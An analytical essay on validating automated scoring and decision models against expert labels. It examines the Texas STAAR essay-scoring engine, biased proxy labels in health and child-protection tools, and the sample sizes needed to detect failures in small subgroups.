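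On one tenth-grade short-answer question, the engine agreed with human scorers on 77.0% of answers in the held-out validation sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 84.1%. The gap of 7.1 points exceeded the limit of 5.25, although the agency described it as close to the threshold. On the full random sample, the engine's agreement with humans rose to 79.5%, and the question passed. The rise is odd, because the held-out answers should have been easier to score if they were mostly ones on which humans agreed.

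A possible explanation is that part of the random sample tested the engine on its own training data. Matching counts in the agency's tables suggest that the full sample still included the answers used for retraining, about a quarter of the total. This probably matters little for most questions. For the tenth-grade essay, for instance, the retraining answers made up only 6% of the sample, and QWK was still 0.82 for conventions and 0.87 for ideas. But the report's summary states that every question met the criteria "on the full random sample", and for the question at issue here, the choice of sample decided the result.

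The figures weaken the common complaint that machine scoring produces more zeroes. Rapp told The Texas Tribune that Lewisville had seen a "drastic increase" in zeroes in December 2023, when machine scoring began. The agency replied that the new rubric allowed a zero for answers with no coherent structure or evidence, and that many students who test in December are retaking the exam. On each of the eight essays in the spring sample, the engine was less likely than humans to give a zero for ideas. In fifth grade, humans gave a zero to 47% of the essays and the engine to 38%. These percentages exclude zeroes given by the fixed rules.

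### Results for student groups

The agency reported results separately for girls, boys, Black students, Latino students, White students, economically disadvantaged students, and emergent bilingual students (those still learning English). The smallest count for any group on any question was 3,682, for Black third-graders on the essay. The original validation sample of about 450 was too small for such detailed comparisons.

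Almost every result was within the limits. The exception was the tenth-grade short-answer question that had failed on the held-out sample.

| Tenth-grade students | Two humans agree | Engine and humans agree | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 83.9% | 80.4% | 3.5 |
| Boys | 84.2% | 78.6% | 5.5 |
| Black | 83.1% | 78.4% | 4.7 |
| Latino | 83.3% | 78.6% | 4.8 |
| White | 85.3% | 80.7% | 4.6 |
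| Economically disadvantaged | 83.5% | 78.6% | 4.9 |
| Emergent bilingual | 83.6% | 77.8% | 5.8 |

For every group of students, the engine agreed with human scorers less often than human scorers agreed with each other. The gap exceeded the 5.25-point limit for boys and emergent bilingual students, by about a quarter and half of a percentage point respectively. Because every group had a gap, a hard question seems a likelier explanation than a problem specific to these two groups. The report's opening summary still calls the scoring "accurate, reliable, and fair" and does not mention that the gap exceeded the limit.

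The agency also allowed larger differences in subgroup averages than Williamson, Xi and Breyer recommend. It applied the overall SMD limit of 0.15 to subgroups, but under their subgroup limit of 0.10, at least three questions would have failed for some group. On a third-grade reading question, the engine scored all seven groups too high, by 0.11 to 0.15. It scored conventions too low for boys and White students in the third-grade essay, and for White students in the ninth-grade essay. The gaps are small, and they don't suggest that the engine was harsher on minority students.

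The report has no results for Asian students or for students with disabilities. A shortage of data can't explain the lack of results for Asian students, because about 93,000 answers in the random sample, a tenth of the total, came from students outside the Black, Latino and White groups. The agency could probably have reported at least some of these students separately.

Research on other scoring systems suggests that this would be worth doing. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), by two ETS researchers, compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 13,121 student essays. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o scored about 0.9 points lower than the humans overall, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian and Pacific Islander students. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had not learned from human scores on those essays, whereas the Texas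 engine learns from human scores. The result is therefore weak evidence of the size of any error in Texas, but it shows that the largest gap can be in a group that Texas leaves out.

Kwako and Ormerod (2024) studied a system closer to the Texas engine in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* They trained a language model called XLNet on human scores of persuasive essays, and it did well on QWK, SMD and exact agreement. However, it slightly widened gaps already present in the human scores, which favoured girls over boys and White students over Black students. The model's internal representations of an essay also weakly predicted the writer's group. Good overall agreement therefore doesn't rule out a small group bias. Unlike Texas, Kwako and Ormerod also compared scores by disability.

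All these comparisons take human scores as correct, so they can't reveal a bias that the engine shares with the raters.

### Answers that the figures leave out

Before calculating agreement, the agency removed answers with a condition code, a label for something unusual such as a blank answer or copied text. It wanted to measure how well the engine applies the scoring rubric. But the codes were part of the system that produced students' scores, and they were common on essays. In spring 2024, fixed rules gave an automatic zero to about 10% of all essays, or more than 300,000. In third grade the share was nearly 16%, mostly because essays had eight words or fewer or copied too much from the test.

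Most of these essays may well have deserved a zero. Expert scorers read the answers with too many unfamiliar words and gave at least 97% of them a zero. But no human checked the essays that received an automatic zero, so the published figures don't show how many were mistakes. The public descriptions were also misleading. The agency wrote in December 2023 that answers with condition codes go to human scorers, and ESC Region 13 told schools that two trained humans score each one. By spring 2024, six of the nine codes led to a zero with no human involved.

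The removal of coded answers probably affected some groups more than others. The same ninth-graders answered a short reading question and wrote an essay, and the agency sampled about a tenth of the answers to each. The reading sample contained 12,704 answers from emergent bilingual students, but the essay sample contained only 10,117, or 20% fewer. The drop was 7% for White students, 15% for boys and 7% for girls, most likely because emergent bilingual students and boys wrote more essays that received codes. The difference between emergent bilingual and White students was much smaller in third grade, where the drops were 13% and 11%.

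So the agreement figures for emergent bilingual ninth-graders cover only students who wrote enough English for the engine to score. They exclude students whose essays were handled by a fixed rule, and the agency didn't publish how many codes each student group received. Publishing those numbers and having people read a few hundred of the automatic zeroes would have filled most of the gap with little effort.

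### Rescoring in Dallas and Arlington

Districts and parents who doubt a score can ask for a human to rescore the answer. The fee is $50, which the agency waives if the score rises. Dallas sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received a higher score, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 answers gained points. Statewide, districts had submitted roughly 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests by late July 2025, and scores changed on 28% of the tests submitted.

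Arlington ISD, another large district, asked for 4,370 rescores in 2025. It reported that 935 students' scores rose, 616 of them reached a higher performance level, and 39 met graduation criteria as a result. The agency had not processed the new scores in time for the state ratings that August, so the district appealed. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reported that six of the district's schools received a higher letter grade in December 2025. In 2026, the district submitted 3,268 responses for rescoring, and 22% received higher scores.

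After rescoring, seven students at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas went from failing to passing their English test. But the rescoring results are weak evidence about the engine's overall accuracy. The districts chose which tests to send, and they had a financial reason to choose those whose scores were most likely to rise. The agency also told one superintendent that humans had originally scored some of the rescored answers. Under the agency's rules, rescoring can't lower an answer's score.

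That last rule would produce many increases even if the engine had no tendency to score too low. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human raters gave different scores for ideas to between 41% and 51% of essays, depending on the grade. Their average scores were nearly equal, so the human score was probably higher in roughly half of those cases. A district that sent in essays at random might therefore see the ideas score rise on a fifth to a quarter of them, and Arlington's 22% is in that range. Rescoring by a second human would also raise many scores if the two humans often disagreed.

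A Texas court considered the rescoring results in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had challenged the state's testing and ratings. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". He is correct, but the same limit applies to the agency's validation, which also measures agreement with humans. The agency therefore has to give human scores the same weight in rescoring as it does in validation.

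The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Of about 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring in 2025, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on the 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted also rose. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the humans differed by two or more points on only about 7% of third-grade essays, both for ideas and for conventions. Careful selection by districts could account for some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that many of the submitted tests had received automatic zeroes, which were most common in third grade and which the 2024 agreement figures exclude. A human who thought such an essay deserved a score above zero could raise it by several points. This is only a guess, because the published rescoring figures don't show how the engine reached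 its original scores.

The best evidence would be the random sample from 2025, because the Texas Education Agency chose the answers and scores could differ in either direction. But on 20 July 2026, the agency's list of reports had automated-scoring studies only for spring 2023 and spring 2024. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it still compares the engine with human scorers throughout the scoring period, and that it pauses scoring and retrains the engine if their scores differ too much. It therefore presumably has figures that could answer the question "What happened in third grade?", which Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, has asked.

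## When expert decisions are the wrong standard

Texas judged its engine against human scores, as the benefits office judged its model against caseworkers' decisions. Four faults in the reference labels can make the second premise, that the experts' decisions are correct, false:

- Random error: a caseworker misreads a payslip, and a colleague would probably have read it correctly.
- Shared error: most caseworkers make the same mistake about the same kind of claim.
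- Wrong target: the label records something other than what the institution wants to know.
- Missing labels: nobody can label some of the cases, because of how the institution treated them earlier.

Random error is the least dangerous of these. Careless slips by caseworkers, like those of erratic essay raters, make a good model look slightly worse than it is. They seldom make a bad model look acceptable, unless the office requires only that the model agree with caseworkers as often as caseworkers agree with one another. A model trained on thousands of decisions is also unlikely to repeat the slips on new claims, because they follow no pattern.

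### Errors that experts share

Shared errors do follow a pattern, so a model can learn them. Suppose the benefits office's sample of 3,000 claims includes 300 from self-employed people, of whom 200 are entitled to support. The old form had no box for irregular income, so the caseworkers wrongly refused 80 of the 200. They decided every other claim correctly. The office tests one model that copies the caseworkers exactly and another that follows the regulations exactly.

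| Claimants | Claims | Copying model: agreement | Copying model: correct | Rule-following model: agreement | Rule-following model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 2,700 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-employed | 300 | 100% | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| All | 3,000 | 100% | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The office can see only the two agreement columns, which would lead it to choose the wrong model. This can happen even though reporting agreement separately for each group is a standard way to look for unfair treatment. The copying model has perfect agreement for self-employed claimants, while the rule-following model seems to get more than a quarter of their claims wrong. If the copying model decided all 100,000 claims each year, it would wrongly refuse about 2,700 self-employed people.

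The office might notice that caseworkers grant few claims from self-employed people, but this could be because few of those applicants qualify. To find out, someone would have to check a batch of refusals against the regulations.

Essay scoring carries the same risk. In *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, an ETS overview, Zhang (2013) warns that a program that learns from human scores could inherit the raters' biases, but also describes computers as free of stereotypes about groups of test takers. Both can be true. If raters gave second-language writers unfairly low scores, a program with no stereotypes about those writers may still learn to mark down phrases that are common in their essays, and it would then do so more consistently than any of the raters.

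### Labels that stand for the wrong thing

A label can be accurate and still record the wrong thing. The two best-documented examples come from systems that predict a recorded event, and neither system was accepted for matching expert decisions, but expert labels can have the same fault. For example, a caseworker may refuse a claim because the claimant sent the wrong documents, not because he had no right to support.

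Many American health systems use commercial software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program. It predicted which patients' care would cost the most, although the health system wanted to find the sickest patients.

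Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared each score with the patient's later health, which they measured from diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

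This happened because Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year). They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. They report that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

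The researchers also note that cost looked like an effective stand-in for health by some measures of accuracy. A developer who compared predicted cost with actual cost, even separately for Black and White patients, could have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they had health records to compare with the cost data. Their main measure of health is also imperfect, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But that would tend to hide illness among the Black patients, so the true gap may be larger. The health system also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra help, which even a perfect measure of illness would not establish.

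In child protection, the label itself can be partly an agency's decision. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool gives the screener a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that, if the county investigates, a court will remove the child from home within two years. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, but supervisors can overrule the tool, and in the early data they did so almost a quarter of the time.

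In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) explain that the developers used removal as their label because it is easy to observe and a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Call screeners also don't decide on removals, so they can't make the tool's predictions come true. An early version had a second score, for the chance that someone would report a family again if the county did not investigate. The county reviewed that score on real cases and found it a poor guide to which reports needed investigation.

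But investigators, their supervisors and the courts still decide which children to remove, and they may treat some families differently from others. Chouldechova and colleagues call this problem "target variable bias", and it makes their own test results hard to interpret. They rebuilt the original tool and tested it on reports that the county had investigated. Among cases with the highest score, 50% of those involving Black children led to removal, compared with 30% for White children. They took this as a sign that the tool overestimated the risk to White children relative to Black children. But if the authorities removed Black children more readily for the same maltreatment, some of the gap would come from those decisions rather than from the tool.

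There is some evidence of such a difference elsewhere. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research from Michigan by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls involving Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

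Their own study of Allegheny is favourable to the tool, which two of the three authors disclose that they built. They compared the county's decisions before and after it adopted the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and afterwards the gap narrowed by about 3 points. This result doesn't depend on whether removals are a good measure of maltreatment.

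Their claim that decisions also became more accurate does depend on it. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a decision not to investigate as a mistake if a child from the report enters foster care within six months. Such mistakes fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. In an endnote, they accept that removals may be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool probably didn't change how often this happened. That is plausible, because investigators never see the score. But the developers trained the tool to predict removals, so it would tend to reduce these mistakes whether or not the removals were justified.

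Chouldechova and colleagues suggest an "oracle test", a thought experiment in which we imagine an oracle that predicts the label perfectly and ask which worries remain. An oracle for health costs would still give too little help to sick people who can't get to a doctor. An oracle for the benefits office would predict every caseworker's decision, and 80 self-employed people in the sample would still lose money they were entitled to.

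### Labels that exist only for some cases

An institution that distrusts its experts' decisions may prefer outcome validation, which tests a model against what happened later. But the institution's own past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which is known as the selective labels problem. For example, a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have.

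Suppose 100 people with irregular incomes apply for a loan. The loan officer interviews them all, without recording her impressions, and lends to the 20 who seem most reliable. Of those, 18 repay. A model that learns from the bank's files will find that 90% of borrowers with irregular incomes repaid, so it may approve all 100 applicants. A test on other past borrowers will seem to confirm the 90% rate, because she chose them in the same way. But if only half of the 80 people she refused would have repaid, the rate for all 100 is 58%. She may also have refused good applicants out of prejudice, and the files wouldn't reveal this because those applicants never received loans to repay.

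The Allegheny developers faced this problem. Of their 76,964 records, one for each child on each report, they trained and tested their models only on the 46,503 that the county had investigated. For the other 40%, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to removal, although the tool is meant to help screeners decide which reports to investigate. Early analyses suggested that the models also worked well on children whom the county had first screened out but investigated soon afterwards because of a new report. Those children may differ from the ones nobody reported again, and Chouldechova and colleagues say the question needs considerably more work.

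Kleinberg and colleagues studied the same problem in bail decisions, where it may be reasonable to assume that cases reach judges at random. If so, a lenient judge will release some defendants like those a strict judge would jail, and their later behaviour supplies some of the missing outcomes. Outcomes are still missing for defendants whom every judge would jail. The approach doesn't transfer easily to Allegheny, because call screeners and supervisors there share an office and influence one another's decisions.

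Expert decisions avoid this gap, because the file on a refused claim still contains the caseworker's decision. The benefits office may therefore have to choose between complete labels that could be wrong and more trustworthy labels with many missing, unless it is willing to grant some doubtful claims at random. Expert labels can have gaps too. In Texas, no human scored the essays that fixed rules automatically gave a zero.

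### Radiologists' labels at an American hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, in the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months in 2019. The managers were evaluating five AI tools, one each for outlining brain tumours on MRI scans, estimating children's bone age from hand X-rays, looking for breast cancer on mammograms, classifying breast lesions on ultrasound images, and sorting chest X-rays by urgency. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews.

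All five tools came with high accuracy figures, usually an AUC. The managers then looked at who had supplied the reference labels, and at this stage they judged the labels mainly by the labellers' credentials. For the brain tumour tool, four physicians had followed a common protocol and a certified neuroradiologist had approved their work. The managers were frustrated that they couldn't find out who had labelled the bone age images. One said she would trust the tool more if she knew that experienced pediatric radiologists, not college students, had labelled them.

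The hospital then tested the tools on its own patients, using labels from its own radiologists. None of the five met expectations. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool "takes half the scalp with it". Another wondered whether the bone age tool's developers had trained it on a different standard from the hospital's.

That could well be true. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with pictures in a medical atlas, but they don't all use the same atlas, and one radiologist may give different answers on different days. Because the hospital mostly judged the tools against its own experts, a poor result could mean that the tool was bad or that two groups of experts disagreed. An outline that includes the scalp is plainly the tool's mistake, but the bone age result is harder to interpret. The study is good evidence that agreement with one group of experts may not carry over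 to another, and weaker evidence about which group was right. It also covers only one hospital, and the tools are now old.

Some of the labels depended on choices by the managers. In the chest X-ray trial, they changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many patients the tool moved up the queue. For most cases, the two breast cancer trials treated one radiologist's judgement as the correct answer, with laboratory results or a three-month follow-up where these existed. Doctors usually order a biopsy when they suspect cancer, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooked is the least likely to have a laboratory result. If the tool overlooks the same cancer, the test may count its answer as correct. Radiologists in the United States miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram.

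The managers eventually began to question how much they could learn from expert labels. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the labels as "know-what", the conclusions experts reach, and contrast them with "know-how", the practices experts use to deal with uncertainty. The ultrasound tool worked from two marked areas of an ultrasound image, whereas a radiologist would compare the image with the mammogram and might order another scan. Doctors who label single images for a developer can't do some of those checks, so their labels may be less reliable than their decisions about real patients.

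*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), a later article for managers, discusses the term "ground truth". The term normally means information known to be true from objective evidence, but AI developers use it for reference labels, the data an algorithm learns from, so it can make a radiologist's opinion sound like an established fact.

### When expert judgement is the only standard

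Some decisions have no later outcome to check them against. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, but no later event will show whether an essay deserved a 4. The practical answer is to use several trained readers, though it may seem pointless to ask whether they are right if essay quality is theirs to judge. According to Zhang, tests with serious consequences typically use more than one rater for each response, with large disagreements resolved if necessary.

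A panel helps most when its members' errors are independent. Suppose each rater's random error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging four raters reduces that to 0.4 points, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.2. But if every rater scores second-language writers half a point too low, the average will also be half a point too low, however many raters there are.

Zhang lists seven common errors and biases among human raters. The last column below is an inference from the descriptions, not Zhang's finding.

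| Error | Description | Does a panel of independent raters reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | A rater judges erratically or interprets the rubric differently from others | Yes |
| Severity or leniency | Some raters consistently give low scores and others high ones | Yes, if the panel includes both kinds |
| Perception difference | The essays a rater has just scored affect the next score | Yes, if the raters read in different orders |
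| Rater drift | A rater, or a group of raters, applies different standards over time | Only if the raters don't drift together |
| Halo effect | One feature of an essay affects the judgement of the whole | Only if different features impress different raters |
| Scale shrinkage | Raters avoid the highest and lowest scores | Not if most raters do it |
| Stereotyping | A fixed impression of a group affects the scores of its members | Not if the raters share the impression |

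Sending disagreements to a senior rater has the same limitation. If two raters both mark an essay down because of its dialect, they agree, and nobody sends it to the senior rater. Testing organisations train raters to apply one rubric, which makes their scores more consistent, but this can hide the problem because raters who learn the same mistake also agree more. It helps to choose raters with different backgrounds, who are less likely to share a prejudice, and to keep them from seeing one another's scores. Even a very good panel can't correct a label that stands for the wrong thing, or supply outcomes that nobody observed.

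A testing organisation can test for some errors that raters share even when it has no outcome to compare their scores with. Stereotyping is one such error, because the raters' own rubric doesn't allow an essay's score to depend on who wrote it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, describe an experiment in which health professionals would see two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. A testing organisation could similarly give the same essay to different raters under different names. If the average scores differ, the raters are making a mistake that no measure of agreement among them would have shown. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, since a name is much easier to change than most of what people associate with a group. Raters who ignore the name might still penalise a dialect,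 and it would then be hard to tell whether they were biased or applying the rubric's rules on grammar.

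## How many cases it takes to see a subgroup failure

The benefits office's third premise is that its 3,000 claims include enough cases from every group that matters. This can be false even if the caseworkers decided every claim correctly. The calculations below assume that they did.

### A group that the total hides

The margin of error for an agreement rate p in n random cases is about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). For 95% agreement in 3,000 claims, the margin is 0.8 points, so the rate for all claims is very probably between 94.2% and 95.8%.

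Now suppose that 2% of claimants live in temporary accommodation, and that the model agrees with caseworkers on only 60% of their claims.

| Claimants | Claims in sample | Agreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In temporary accommodation | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| All others | 2,940 | 2,814 | 95.7% |
| All | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% |

If the model had done as well on the small group as on everyone else, the total would have been 95.7%. The failure lowers the total by 0.7 points, which is less than the margin of error. But the office receives about 2,000 claims a year from people in temporary accommodation, so the model would decide about 800 of them differently from a caseworker.

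If the claim form has a box for temporary accommodation, the office can find this failure in a few minutes by making a table from the data it already has. The margin of error for 60% agreement in 60 cases is about 12 points, which leaves the group far below 95%.

A group that makes up 0.2% of claimants is harder to check, because the sample will contain about six of its claims. Six cases can still reveal a large failure. If the office investigates whenever it finds two or more disagreements among the six, it has a 77% chance of investigating a group with 60% agreement and only a 3% chance of investigating one with 95% agreement. But it has just a 22% chance of investigating a group with 85% agreement.

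The office may also have no record of who lives in temporary accommodation. The 60 claims are still in the sample, but nobody can pick them out, and a sample ten times larger would have the same problem. Someone would have to ask the claimants or read the files. (Finding groups that nobody has thought to name is a separate task.)

An institution may report that it checked for differences between groups and found none. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that such a result has at least three possible explanations: there is no difference, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal one. The reported result looks the same in each case. Their paper presents *KAISEN*, an audit procedure that they tried out on synthetic patient data.

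### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the model agrees with caseworkers on all 60 claims from a group. It may still disagree with them on some of the group's future claims. If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 5% standard, is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n

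The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Cases with no disagreements | Highest plausible disagreement rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After a perfect result in 60 cases, the disagreement rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, which is no better than the office's overall figure. With only six cases, it could be as high as 39%, or 78 disagreements a year in a group of 200 claimants. The rule of three overstates the rate for very small groups, so the office should use the exact formula for them.

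Nearly perfect results are also hard to interpret in small groups. If the model matches the caseworkers on 28 of 30 claims, the true agreement rate could be from about 78% to 99%. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, a paper on simulated survey respondents, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) say that a subgroup with thirty human respondents can't support a strong claim for or against validity.

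An institution therefore has to decide what to assume when it has little data. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe two kinds of test. In an "optimist" test, the institution assumes that the model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, while in a "pessimist" test, it assumes that the model fails some group until the data show that it meets the standard for all of them. Most small groups will pass the optimist test, regardless of how well the model performs for them, and fail the pessimist test.

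Suppose the office takes the pessimist's approach and wants evidence that agreement in a group is above 85%. Even with no disagreements at all, it needs at least 19 cases, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. And a group whose true rate is 95% will produce 19 agreements in a row only 38% of the time. With 60 cases the test becomes practical. The office can pass a group that has no more than four disagreements, which will let through a group at 85% about 4% of the time and a group at 95% about 82% of the time. (The simple formula that Himmelreich and colleagues give for their tests breaks down when a group has no disagreements, because its margin of error is then zero. An exact calculation like this one avoids the problem.)

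Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, consider the optimist's test suitable for outside auditors, who want to be able to conclude that a model is unfair. They suggest that an institution's own auditors may prefer to reverse the test so that they can conclude that the model is fair. The benefits office likewise wants to claim that the model is safe to use on everyone. It should probably use the pessimist's test, because with too few cases the optimist's test can miss unfairness that harms claimants. If the model fails the pessimist's test for one group, the office can still use it for the others while caseworkers continue to decide that group's claims.

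### Cases needed to detect a lower rate

The office can also work out in advance how many cases it needs. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of noticing that agreement in a group is q rather than 95%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard approximation is:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(q × (1 − q))) ÷ (0.95 − q)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the power). For q = 0.85, (0.427 + 0.300) ÷ 0.10 = 7.27, and squaring this gives 53 cases. If the office draws its sample at random and the group makes up 1% of claimants, it needs about 5,300 claims to get 53 from the group.

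| Agreement in the group | Cases needed from the group | Random sample if the group is 10% of claimants | If it is 1% | If it is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 53 | 530 | 5,300 | 26,500 |
| 90% | 185 | 1,850 | 18,500 | 92,500 |
| 92% | about 480 | 4,800 | 48,000 | 240,000 |

Halving the group's share of claims doubles the sample needed, while halving the gap from ten points to five multiplies it by about 3.5. To find a five-point gap in a group that makes up 0.2% of claims, the office would need a random sample almost as large as a full year's claims.

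These figures are near the minimum. By an exact calculation, an office that reviews 53 cases and investigates at six or more disagreements will catch a group with 85% agreement about 83% of the time, and will raise a false alarm for a group with 95% agreement about 5% of the time. The formula that Singh and colleagues recommend would require about 100 cases for the same ten-point gap. It is more conservative because it uses the wider spread of results in a failing group throughout, whereas the formula above uses the narrower spread of a healthy group to set the threshold. An office that can review 100 cases should do so.

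The number of cases needed also depends on what the office measures. Singh and colleagues used American census data to test a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared its results for white people and for Black people, who made up 7% of the data. The model predicted a high income for 44% of the white group and 35% of the Black group, and they calculated that an audit would need 855 people to detect that gap. The model also correctly identified 79% of the white high earners but only 68% of the Black ones. This gap is larger, but an audit would need 1,379 people to detect it, partly because only actual high earners count toward the comparison.

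This is a serious problem in medicine, where the most important cases are often rare. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model finds 95% or only 85% of the cancers in a group that makes up 1% of its patients. It needs 53 patients from the group who have cancer. If 5% of the group has cancer, that means 1,060 patients from the group, which takes a random sample of 106,000 patients. A validation report that gives only the number of patients in each group can therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

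Medical statisticians have published sample-size methods for years, but Singh and colleagues note that the earlier guidance covered measures such as the AUC, not gaps in error rates between groups. Fairness gets more attention in newer work. The references in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) include a three-part series by Riley, Collins and others on sample sizes for developing "fair and precise" clinical prediction models. But an institution that buys a finished model needs a sample size for validating it, not for developing one.

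### Combined groups

The office might check only a few broad groups, such as older claimants and private tenants. The next table shows an invented result for 3,000 claims, with 750 in each combination of age and tenancy.

| | Private tenants | Social tenants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| 40 and over | 91% | 99% | 95% |
| All | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The model agrees with caseworkers in exactly 95% of cases for young claimants, older claimants, private tenants and social tenants alike, but it disagrees with them nine times as often on young social tenants as on young private tenants. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intended it. Their example is a model that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black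 women.

The remedy is simple here because 750 claims give each combination a margin of about two points. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four age bands, two sexes, five kinds of household and four kinds of income make 160 groups, with an average of 19 claims each. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from just six attributes, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. The office's sample would average about one claim per group.

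Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. If the model does equally well on all 160 groups and the office tests each at the 5% level, about eight will appear to fail by chance. A test on 19 claims will also detect a group with 85% agreement only about half the time. The office would end up with a list of both real failures and false alarms, and couldn't tell from the list alone which were which.

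The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes each test much stricter, and the number of cases needed to detect 85% agreement rises from 53 to about 118 per group. Roy and colleagues use a milder correction in their audit, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the office flags.

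The benefits office has an archive of old claims, which gives it a less demanding option. It can use the first round of tests to flag groups where the system may be failing, then test a new sample from each flagged group. Of eight false alarms, fewer than one on average would recur in the second round at the 5% level. Each new sample also has to be big enough to detect a real failure.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) shows that even in a large dataset, most subgroups can be too small. Adu Bonsu divided 50,650 intensive-care admissions into 158 groups chosen in advance, using features such as age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis. For each group, he compared how well two models predicted which patients would die in hospital. Although the study measured prediction of deaths rather than agreement with experts, the problem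 of group size is the same. He could calculate the required size for 156 groups, and only 57 of them were large enough. These included three-quarters of the groups defined by a single feature, fewer than a third of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three.

Heart patients aged 80 and over scored highest on the index of vulnerability, but even that group's 581 patients were too few for a firm conclusion. The index was also unstable. The groups that ranked highest in one part of the data were not those with the largest gaps between the models in another part, and the two rankings had a correlation of just 0.03. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real gap, the method reported one 61% of the time. An institution that ranks its subgroups and investigates only the worst may therefore spend most of its effort on gaps that are due to chance.

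Some auditors avoid significance tests and flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as ten percentage points. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, show the problems with applying the same limit to groups of every size. They divided a dataset of American criminal defendants into training and test cases in 20 random ways and compared how often a model gave each group a favourable prediction. One small group was flagged in about half of the divisions, so the result depended on how the data happened to be divided. On census data, a large group was not flagged because its gap was below ten points, even though the gap was too consistent to be due to chance.

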